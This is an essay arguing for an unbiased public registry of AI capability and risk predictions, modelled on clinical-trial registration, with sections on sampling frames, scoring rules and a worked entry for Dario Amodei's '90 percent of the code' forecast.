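# Building an unbiased public record of predictions about AI capabilities and risks

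## Why AI predictions are hard to score, and how medicine faced the same problem

A prediction registry is a public, dated record of predictions that people enter before anyone knows the outcome. Medicine has had one for clinical trials since 2000. Researchers record what they plan to measure before they measure it, so anyone can later compare the published results with the plan. In interviews, essays and social media posts, company heads, academics and commentators predict what AI systems will do and what harm they may cause, but few of these predictions leave a record that a stranger could score.

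Calls for experts to record their predictions about AI go back to at least August 2023. Ajeya Cotra observed that month, in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence called *Language models surprised us*, that machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions. She urged experts to put on record what they expected in 2024 and 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later made a similar invitation to the public in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

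A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim, such as "70 percent likely by the end of 2027" instead of "it will happen soon". The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asks for the number because it shows whether a forecaster who was wrong had been confident or merely guessing. Resolution is the decision, made after the deadline, on what happened, and the resolution criteria are the written rules for making it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school students, and the best model solved about 7 percent of them when it came out in January 2021. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions, though a group of superforecasters predicted scores on MATH that were far too low.

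### Three faults in the public record

The evidence usually offered on whether AI experts predict well is anecdotal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by a date that has now passed, and radiologists are still working. Another forecaster correctly predicted that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both forecasts appear in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website whose editors log "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 they had logged eleven predictions and settled five, of which one had come true. Readers can infer almost nothing about AI forecasters in general from that 20 percent success rate, because loud predictions tend to be bold, and the site omits the duller forecasts that the same people got right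 and the equally wild ones that everybody has forgotten.

Readers usually lack the full set of predictions that a person or group made. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata calls that yearly list a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI in the near term. The State of AI Report is a rare exception, having graded all 69 of its own forecasts.

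In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, the philosopher Hong Hui Choi uses coin flips to show how badly results can mislead when the total number of attempts is left out. A researcher reports twenty flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, which looks like a pattern that needs explaining. But the researcher had preregistered thirty-five flips, and someone free to choose which fifteen to leave out can often make a pattern from noise. Choi argues that track records can mislead in the same way, because a method that produces mostly false theories will look reliable to people who hear only about the true ones.

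A second fault appears when the definition of the outcome changes after the prediction. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted a world "in three to six months" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", but did not specify whose code. Seven months later Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, then added that it held for many teams, but "not uniformly". This narrowed the prediction to a few firms. Even then, according to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the answer depended on which code one counted. Based partly on private conversations, the post estimates that AI wrote roughly 50 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff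 merged into shared projects, and closer to 90 percent of all useful code, including one-off scripts.

By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing the forecast as largely true of Anthropic but inaccurate for code overall, with most other businesses at 20 to 40 percent. It also gave the deadline as "six to nine" months instead of three to six. All of this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. With no written entry to check, speakers and reporters work from memory, and people tend to remember a forecast that nearly came true as more accurate than it was.

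Some predictions are too vague to test. The worst are about "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which is roughly a system that can do whatever a human mind can. In jessicata's list, one forecaster defines it as AI capable of doing all jobs, and another as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does. These standards are very different, but both forecasters stated theirs. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

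Suppose someone in 2023 had predicted AGI by early 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that human-level AI was already here, so they could have marked the prediction correct. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at about the same time that AGI "could arrive in 5 years" (quoted in Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*), so he could have looked at the same systems and marked it wrong. OpenAI and Microsoft have agreed that an expert panel will verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how the panel is supposed to decide.

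### What medicine did

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who receive a placebo or another treatment. Before it starts, the investigators should choose a primary outcome, the one measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths from any cause within five years. They will also measure many other outcomes, called secondary outcomes.

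Choosing the primary outcome in advance matters because a useless drug can appear to work by luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. A team that tests a useless drug on twenty unrelated outcomes therefore has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference. If the team can pick its primary outcome after looking at the data, it can publish that lucky finding as a success.

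Whole trials also went unpublished. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gave the reasons in its 2004 statement *Clinical Trial Registration*. Researchers and editors get excited about large effects, less so about treatments that do worse than the standard one, and least about inconclusive results. Trials that threatened somebody's financial interests were particularly likely to stay unpublished.

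Antidepressant trials show what this did to the evidence. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (De Vries, Roest et al., 2018) covers 105 of them, drawn from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where companies must register every trial they intend to use in seeking approval. The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the first group and only 25 of the second. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive, because the published versions left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one that looked better. A doctor who read every published paper would have counted 62 successes in 77 trials, or 81 percent, although the FDA had judged only about half of the 105 trials positive. Five more papers reported that the drug had failed on the primary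 outcome but still concluded in the abstract that it worked.

Congress had already passed a law in 1997 instructing the National Institutes of Health to create a public registry of trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened on 29 February 2000. Registration stayed voluntary for other trials. The journal editors could put more pressure on researchers, who need publications. They announced that for any trial starting enrolment after 1 July 2005, the eleven ICMJE journals would consider a paper only if the investigators had registered the trial by the time they enrolled their first patient. Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov grew from 13,153 trials to more than 40,000 between 2005 and 2007. In 2007 Congress extended the registration requirement to more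 kinds of trial, required summary results for some of them, and set fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to the site's official *History, Policies, and Laws*.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that registration changed anything. It covers all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012 and that met the study's criteria. Kaplan and Irvin chose trials with direct costs of more than $500,000 a year because investigators nearly always publish trials that large, whatever the result. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. The investigators had registered all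 of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to make that measure their primary outcome afterwards, the later success rate could have looked much like the earlier one. This is the best reason in the paper to think that registration helped lower the success rate, though it doesn't show that any team would have switched measures.

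The before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, because other things also changed around 2000. Routine heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals also tightened their reporting rules. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss one rival explanation, that the later trials were harder tests, because the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60 percent before, 64 after).

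Kaplan and Irvin's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. They counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the work began. For those 18 trials, registration may have discouraged a late switch, but it is very unlikely to have shaped the original plan.

Antidepressant trials show a similar pattern, and the evidence has the same weakness of design. De Vries and colleagues found that all 25 trials completed in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) sorted much the same trials by the age of the drug and found that faithful reporting of negative trials rose from 11 percent for older drugs to 47 percent for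 newer ones. More than half of the negative trials of newer drugs were therefore still unpublished or reported misleadingly. Audits that compare journal articles with registries also still find switched outcomes.

### From a trial to a prediction

The ICMJE listed what an acceptable registry must record about each trial. Most of these items have a counterpart in a prediction, and comparing Amodei's sentence about code with the list shows how much information a registry would have required.

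| In a trial | In a prediction | "90 percent of the code" |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Named forecaster | Dario Amodei |
| Hypothesis | Claim, with a probability | AI writes 90 percent of code; no probability |
| Primary outcome | Measurement named in the resolution criteria | Unstated: lines written, lines merged, or useful work |
| Eligibility criteria for patients | Which companies, systems or tasks count | Unstated |
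| Comparison group | Baseline, a simple reference forecast such as "no change" | None |
| Registration date and end of follow-up | Entry date and deadline | 10 March 2025; June to September 2025 |
| Funding source | Forecaster's financial interest | Heads a company that sells AI for coding |
| Reported results | Resolution by an adjudicator who did not make the prediction | Amodei's own verdict, in October 2025 |
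| Target number of patients | No counterpart | – |

The blank in the last row matters most. A trial pools many patients (the median among Turner and colleagues' newer trials was about 440), so luck largely averages out and a doctor can learn something from one trial. A prediction concerns only one event. At the same March 2025 talk, Amodei gave a "maybe 70 or 80 percent" chance that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. If no such models appear by then, that won't refute the forecast, because it left a 20 or 30 percent chance of that outcome.

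It takes many predictions to show whether someone's probabilities are accurate. A forecaster who correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 70 percent chance will still see five or fewer of them happen about 15 percent of the time. AI predictions are also usually related. A surprise in the overall pace of progress can change the outcomes of dozens of them at once, so fifty predictions may provide far less information than fifty patients in a trial. This makes the denominator even more important for predictions than it was for trials.

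Revisions also need different rules in a prediction registry than in a trial registry. Changing a trial's primary outcome after seeing some of the data undermines the test, but forecasters should update their probabilities when they learn, for example, that a new model has doubled the best score on a benchmark. A prediction registry therefore has to encourage revisions, provided that each is recorded as an amendment, with the change declared, dated and explained and the old version still visible. A forecaster can move from 30 to 60 percent on the same question, but changing the wording from "the code" to "the code at Anthropic" makes it a new question.

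The hardest difference to fix is that an AI company can influence the outcome it predicts. Drug companies also want particular results, but a well-run trial assigns the drug at random and hides the assignment from patients and doctors. No similar safeguard applies when an AI company makes a forecast about its own engineers. Redwood Research notes that staff may use AI as much as possible simply to learn how to get the most from it and to test their own product, and that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. Both raise the share of code that AI writes much more than they raise the amount of useful work done. A chief executive who wanted the 90 percent forecast to come true could order more of both, and could also choose when to release a model or which benchmarks to train it for. Entries from AI companies therefore need to state what the forecaster controls, and the most useful entries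 will concern outcomes that outsiders measure and the company cannot easily influence.

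## Choosing whose predictions go into the record

The antidepressant studies could measure what journals had left out because the FDA held a file on every trial. No agency does this for AI predictions, which are also harder to identify than trials. A trial clearly starts when the first patient enrols, but a prediction may be half a sentence in a podcast. Anyone who wants a denominator for AI predictions therefore has to decide in advance whose predictions count and where to look for them. The result is what survey researchers call a sampling frame, the list of people or documents that could be included.

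A registry can get its predictions in three ways, each of which introduces a different bias. Its staff can collect predictions that people make in public, or ask a fixed panel the same questions on a schedule. Alternatively, someone with authority can require entries from a defined group, such as the companies that build the most capable models.

### Collecting public statements

People who expect powerful AI soon say so more often than people who expect it late or never. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasting, gave several reasons. Authors like to publish views that will surprise their readers. People who expect human-level AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers prefer more worrying books. People who are optimistic about a field are also more likely to join it, so even experts' predictions may be biased toward early dates.

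Compilers can then add bias. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's) by 2029. A dataset of AI predictions listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and left out Kapor's side. The same dataset drew on a group whose members had said whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded only the "within 70 years" answers as predictions, so the group seemed to expect AI in 70 years almost regardless of what most of its members believed.

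*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known analysis of that dataset. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Thirty-four of those 95 (36 percent) placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites the result as "moving horizon" bias, though it warns that the data are limited.

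Another of the paper's findings, that experts and non-experts predict alike, was a mistake. Grace noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. They agreed that this was an error. Kurzweil and four other forecasters appeared on both sides of the comparison.

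Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups and found large differences. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 percent more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27 and 23 percent, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, 13 and 50 percent. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But a compiler who drew mainly on one of these groups would have reported a very different consensus depending on which group it was.

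Surveys help show how much the bias towards early dates matters, because people who would never write an essay about AI may still answer a survey. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar groups in the same dataset. The median dates from the surveys were typically about one decade later than those from the statements, and up to two decades later. AI Impacts described the comparison as rough and did not try to control for most variables. The gap also does not show which dates were more accurate.

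More recent records show that whether forecasters seem to overestimate or underestimate AI can depend on which predictions are sampled. Most of the public predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded had overestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a panel of experts underestimated AI on a benchmark of hard programming problems.

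### Asking a fixed panel

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to survey about once a month for at least three years. The panel had completed ten surveys by the time the institute published *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, and the tenth closed on 7 July 2026. Everyone gets the same five or six questions, so no forecast enters the record merely because it was striking.

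Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain how they chose the members. They wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up a frame for each of four groups:

- For computer science, they took highly cited AI researchers and the lead authors of top-rated papers at two major conferences.
- For economics, they used citation rankings and the membership of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and later added people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI.
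- For industry, they listed contributors to leading models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- For policy, they picked five research staff at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

An outsider could repeat most of these steps, and the paper reports small departures from the plan, such as a clerical error that led the team to invite 57 economists from one ranking instead of 50. It also reports that the database used to find names for the industry group had no contact details for three of the ten best-funded companies, so the team left those companies out of that part of the sample.

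The full frame contained 4,013 people. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts, about one for every twelve names in the frame. Superforecasters were far more willing to take part, and 60 of the 67 invited did. The public sample had 1,400 members, mostly people who had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies.

Few of the invited experts accepted, so it matters a great deal who declined. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the experts invited but only 8 percent of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in risks from AI, made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, their main results hardly changed. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics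 they measured had little effect on those results. But weighting only makes the answers of the lab employees who did respond count for more. If those who didn't respond expect something different, perhaps because they have seen unreleased models, weighting can't recover their views.

Some people decline because they reject the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer a survey about human-level AI and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the survey, quote his refusal in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of their 2014 paper. To find out what other non-respondents thought, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email, and three replied. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, the opposite of what Dreyfus's refusal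 would suggest. But three answers are too few to show what non-respondents generally thought, and the people who replied when pressed may differ from the 25 who didn't.

Dropout can bias a panel after it starts. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, then by 4 percent between the second and third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, in spring 2026. About 400 had taken part in the first three waves, so the panel had kept roughly two-thirds of them. The institute measured changes of opinion only among those 264 people, so a change in who responded could not be mistaken for a change of opinion. A registry should likewise measure changes in accuracy only among the forecasters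 who stay, because if poor forecasters tend to quit, average accuracy will rise even if nobody improves.

A panel also collects no forecasts on questions its organisers didn't think to ask. LEAP's questions come partly from academic papers, prediction platforms and the public writings of leading AI figures, and its members can suggest more. LEAP can therefore ask hundreds of other people about a chief executive's public claim, although few of them will be chief executives. Murphy and colleagues note that lab leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI for 2026 to 2029, while the average expert on the panel gave a 23 percent chance to the "rapid" scenario closest to those claims. The most prominent statements clearly no longer followed the old habit of placing AI about twenty years away. Public statements and surveys still differed, but this difference can't show how speaking in public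 affects a forecast, because the lab leaders and the panel are different people.

### Requiring entries from a defined group

Compulsory entries would bring in the lab employees who are missing from a voluntary panel. Medical journals could make trial registration a condition of publication, but a chief executive doesn't need a journal to publish a forecast, so the requirement would have to come from a law or an agreement among the companies.

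Somebody would also have to define the group. Murphy and colleagues defined "top AI labs" as the ten labs behind the twenty models trained with the most computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI. A registry could apply that rule as of a fixed date. The rule would leave out a small company that had found a way to train a strong model with less computing power, so the registry would need to update the list on a fixed schedule.

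Because companies could not decline, the bias would come from what they say rather than from who answers. A company that must publish a forecast, and will look bad if it fails, has good reason to write one that is almost certain to come true. OpenAI's voluntary forecasts already tend to be like this. In one that jessicata quotes, the company expected AI in 2026 to be capable of "very small discoveries", a standard that almost any new result might meet. A requirement to forecast would therefore achieve little unless outsiders wrote the questions and put the same ones to every company. Even then, the answers would be official positions, which may differ from what the company's researchers believe. Asking those researchers separately, under a promise of anonymity, would show how large the difference is.

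### Grading old predictions

Retrospective ledgers collect predictions that people have already made, often ones whose deadlines have passed. They are quick to build and satisfying to read, but whoever picks the predictions and writes the grading rules may already know what happened.

The AI Forecast Ledger is a small project, but its published entry on Geoffrey Hinton's radiologist forecast illustrates the problem. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The editors created the entry in June 2026, five years after the deadline. Their rule counts the prediction as met if falling demand or headcount showed that AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and as failed if the workforce kept growing. They found that the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3 percent, from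 30,723 to 36,024, and marked the prediction as missed.

But Hinton's forecast was about how well deep learning would perform. A direct test would have given the same scans to AI systems and radiologists in 2021 and compared their error rates. Headcount instead tests the advice to stop training radiologists. Software could read scans better than doctors even while hospitals ordered more scans and hired more doctors. Hinton may well have been wrong about performance too, but the Ledger's figures don't measure it. They also run from 2014 to 2023, although the prediction covered 2016 to 2021. The site reports that two AI models checked the verdict and agreed with it. Their agreement may confirm that headcount rose, but it doesn't show that headcount was the right outcome to measure, and the editors chose it after the results were known.

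The Ledger also repeats the mistake made with the Kurzweil bet. The one prediction it lists as a success, about the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, comes from a bet between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. The site credits Yudkowsky with a correct prediction but has no entry for Christiano's side.

Choosing the "loudest" predictions would distort the results even if every grading rule were perfect. Suppose a forecaster, Ana, makes 100 predictions in a year. Eighty are modest, such as a slightly higher score on a benchmark, and 60 of them come true. Twenty are striking, and 4 of those come true. Her apparent hit rate depends on what the record keeps:

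| What the record contains | Predictions | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Striking predictions only | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Every striking hit, but only a quarter of the striking misses | 8 | 4 | 50% |

A sceptic could cite the 20 percent and an admirer the 50 percent, and neither would have misreported a single prediction.

A complete record removes this distortion, but comparing forecasters by their overall hit rates can still be misleading. Suppose another forecaster, Ben, makes 20 modest predictions, of which 15 come true, and 80 striking ones, of which 20 come true. His overall hit rate is 35 percent, compared with Ana's 64, even though he matched her on modest predictions (75 percent each) and beat her on striking ones (25 percent against 20). His overall rate is lower because he made more striking predictions, which are harder to get right. A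 fair comparison requires a record of all of each forecaster's predictions and a measure of how difficult each one was.

### Rules that fix the sample in advance

Suppose a registry wants to cover the leaders of frontier AI companies during 2027. Before the year begins, it publishes its frame, which is the chief executive and chief scientist of each company on a dated list. It defines the frame by job, so it adds successors automatically, and the existing entries of anyone who leaves stay in the record. It also names the sources its staff will read, such as company blogs, the leaders' social media accounts and full transcripts of interviews with certain outlets.

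Every qualifying statement from those sources then goes into the record, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. A statement might qualify if it concerns what AI will do or what harm it will cause, and gives a date or period. A prediction that AI will not do something by 2030 counts as much as a prediction that it will. Statements too vague to score are labeled as such and still count toward a leader's total, because otherwise a leader could keep a clean record by being vague.

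The registry also needs a rule for what counts as one prediction. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* split 65 published predictions about AI and law for 2025 into 141 separate claims. Either number could be the denominator, as long as the registry chooses its rule before anyone sees the results. A leader who repeats one forecast in ten interviews should get one entry with ten dated sources, unless the wording or the probability changes.

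This approach can produce a lot of entries. For example, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* describes a study that extracted 2,218 testable claims from one AI critic's posts between 2022 and 2026. If a registry can't handle that volume for dozens of people, it can choose weeks or documents at random and record every prediction in them. This loses detail but doesn't favour striking claims.

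Two coders should read the same material without seeing each other's choices, with names removed where possible, and a third person should settle their disagreements. In the 2012 study, Armstrong converted all 95 dates by himself, and some required judgement. He took the midpoint of ranges, so a prediction of AI "within thirty years" became fifteen years if he read it as a range and thirty if he read it as an end date. A second coder would show how often such choices matter.

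The registry should publish how often its coders agree, counting only the sentences that at least one of them marked as a prediction. Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 sentences and each marks 20 as predictions, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on only a third of the 30 sentences that at least one of them marked, but on 98 percent of all 1,000, because nearly all the sentences are obviously not predictions.

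The registry should keep retrospective entries in a separate table with their own hit rate and never add them to the prospective total. The same sampling rules apply, but they can't remove hindsight. As a partial remedy, someone who hasn't looked up the result can write the grading rule from the original words and list every reasonable reading. Hinton's remark would then have two lines, one for how well deep learning read scans in 2021 and another for how many radiologists had work, and graders could use the radiologist headcount only for the second.

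## Writing a prediction so that it can be scored

A registry has to write each prediction so that a stranger could later decide whether it came true. Clinical trial designers face the same task with outcomes, because "the patients' depression improved" could describe many different results. *Caveat emptor*, a paper in the journal *Trials*, lists five elements that define an outcome: domain, specific measurement, specific metric, method of aggregation and time point.

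EQUATOR Network's *14. Outcomes*, part of a reporting guideline for randomised trials, illustrates these terms with an example. The domain, or general subject, is depression. The specific measurement is the total score on a named rating scale. The specific metric is the value used for each patient, here the change in score since the trial began. The method of aggregation combines those changes into a result for the group, here the proportion of patients whose score fell by at least half. The time point is eight weeks after randomisation. A team that hadn't chosen the method of aggregation in advance could look at the data, find the proportion disappointing, and report the average change instead.

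*Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* has since extended the list to six elements, after two raters tried to define 3,424 outcomes from 225 registered trials. It makes the cutoff (here, the fall by half) a separate element and replaces the method of aggregation with "variable type", meaning whether each patient's value is a number or a category. Predictions need a cutoff even more than trials do, because a trial can report an average without one, but "will AI write nearly all code?" can't be answered until someone decides how much counts as nearly all.

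### What registrants leave out

Many people who register trials leave these elements blank or vague. *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* (Viergever, Karam and colleagues, 2014) checked random samples of records from registries around the world. In the 2008–09 sample, 38.2 percent of primary outcomes were specific measures that had a usable time frame or didn't need one. By 2012 the figure was 57.6 percent. About a fifth of the 2012 outcomes still named only a domain, such as "quality of life" with no questionnaire, and a few were as vague as "efficacy".

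Records of systematic reviews, which combine the existing studies on a question, were even less complete. Page, Shamseer and Tricco (2018), in *Registration of systematic reviews in PROSPERO*, drew 150 records at random from the main register of such reviews. Only 9 gave all five elements for the primary outcome. Forty-four gave only the domain, and 25 gave a time point.

The registration forms probably explain some of this. Of the 17 registries whose forms Viergever and colleagues examined, 11 had separate boxes for the parts of an outcome. All 11 had a box for the time point, but only two had one for the method of measurement. The register of systematic reviews had a field for timing, but it was optional. Registries also differ in how carefully their staff check entries, so we can't tell from these studies how much a better form would help on its own. A better form is easy to make, though,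 so a prediction registry should give every element its own compulsory box, and staff should return any entry that leaves one empty.

### The same elements in a prediction about AI

Most of the elements apply to predictions too, but a prediction also has to name its source of evidence. Unlike a trial team, which collects its own data, a forecaster usually depends on someone else to run a test and publish the result.

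| Element | In the depression trial | In a prediction about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Depression | The capability, such as answering expert-level exam questions |
| Specific measurement | Total score on a named rating scale | A named test, including its version |
| Specific metric | Each patient's change since the start | Percentage correct, with the attempts, tools and computing budget allowed |
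| Method of aggregation | Proportion of patients who reach the cutoff | Which systems count: public or internal, one company's or any company's |
| Cutoff | Score down by at least half | The threshold, such as 75 percent |
| Time point | Eight weeks after randomisation | The deadline, and whether it applies to the model's release, the test or the published score |
| Source | The trial's own records | A deciding source, and a fallback if it disappears |

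Some of the forecasts that jessicata collected lack some of these. For example, one anonymous forecaster expected "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year", referring to a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The best score jessicata found was 37.2 percent, so the forecast was clearly wrong. But if the best model had scored 73 percent unaided and 77 percent with web search, someone would have had to decide whether search was allowed before scoring the forecast.

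Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would "autonomously work for full days" by mid-2026, but gave no success rate. A system that finishes a day's task half the time is very different from one that finishes it 95 percent of the time. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast on the same list specifies 50 percent reliability on two-week tasks, measured by tests from the research group METR or similar ones. Tamay Besiroglu's bet about AI producing number theory papers good enough for a top journal caps the cost at $100,000 a paper. The cap matters because a system might be able to write such papers only at a price nobody would pay.

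### Ninety percent of the code

In one answer at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei made two forecasts about how much code AI would write. For 90 percent of the code, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He then said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

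These are separate predictions and need separate entries. "I think we'll be there" implies a probability above 50%, while "we may be" gives no probability, so no outcome could count against it. As Redwood Research points out, people often misquote the twelve-month remark as a firm expectation.

People also differed on whose code the prediction was about. The next day Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, publicly disagreed with it and put the number at "more like 20-30%" (Fortune, 2025). He seems to have understood Amodei to mean software in general. Redwood Research read the prediction as being about Anthropic alone and called that reading charitable. A commenter in an online discussion doubted that it was charitable, because AI's share of the code might be highest at companies that write routine, repetitive software.

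Amodei's later accounts of the prediction varied. In September 2025, when the six months ran out, he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range in which the prediction could have either failed or come true. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called it "a very weak criterion".

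Other figures from the company don't settle the question. In January 2026 the head of its coding product put AI's share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). The clearest figure came in June. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. That figure is from fourteen months after the talk, and it still doesn't establish that the share had reached 90 percent.

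Outside assessments mostly went against Amodei. Jessicata marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into production. But a year after the talk, the blog Daring Fireball guessed in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating more than 90 percent of all new lines, because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. For example, if programmers keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, AI's share is 90 percent even though it has replaced none of their work.

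A source used to decide whether a prediction came true needs data from the period the prediction covers, however recently the source was published. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of more than 30 million code contributions, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. The figure was widely reported, and Nolan cited it in January 2026 as evidence of how things stood outside the leading labs. But the data end in early 2025, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute involved in the work, so the study can't be used to judge what had happened by September.

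| Reading of "the code" | Best evidence | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code in use at companies generally | Estimates of 20 to 40 percent, some of them months later | False |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50 percent in October 2025 | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Nearer 90 than 50 percent in October 2025, but hard to measure | Unresolved |
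| Lines merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90 percent on a minority of teams in October 2025 | Probably true |
| Every line generated anywhere, for any purpose | A blogger's guess in March 2026 | Unresolved |

To write the prediction as an entry, someone has to choose one row. Lines merged at Anthropic is the best choice, because the company can count them and they are close to what people usually mean by a programmer's output. In March 2025 the entry could have read as follows:

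- Claim: AI will write at least 90 percent of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases between 11 August and 10 September 2025.
- Probability: 65 percent. Amodei gave none. Redwood Research inferred this figure by assuming he thought the event as likely as not by the middle of his range, four and a half months.
- What counts as AI writing: a model generated the line and no person then rewrote it. Autocomplete doesn't count. (Mark Zuckerberg closed that loophole in a similar forecast about Meta by adding "And I don't mean autocomplete.")
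- What to leave out: code that models generate during their own training, synthetic data and scripts that nobody merges.
- Cutoff: 90.0 percent of all lines across the company, without rounding up and without averaging the teams' percentages.
- Deciding source: a figure from Anthropic, with its counting method, in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) published by 31 December 2025.
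- Fallback: an outside auditor's count of a random sample of merged changes.
- Baseline: no change from the low single digits of February 2025.
- Forecaster's interest: runs the company, sells the product and can influence the result.

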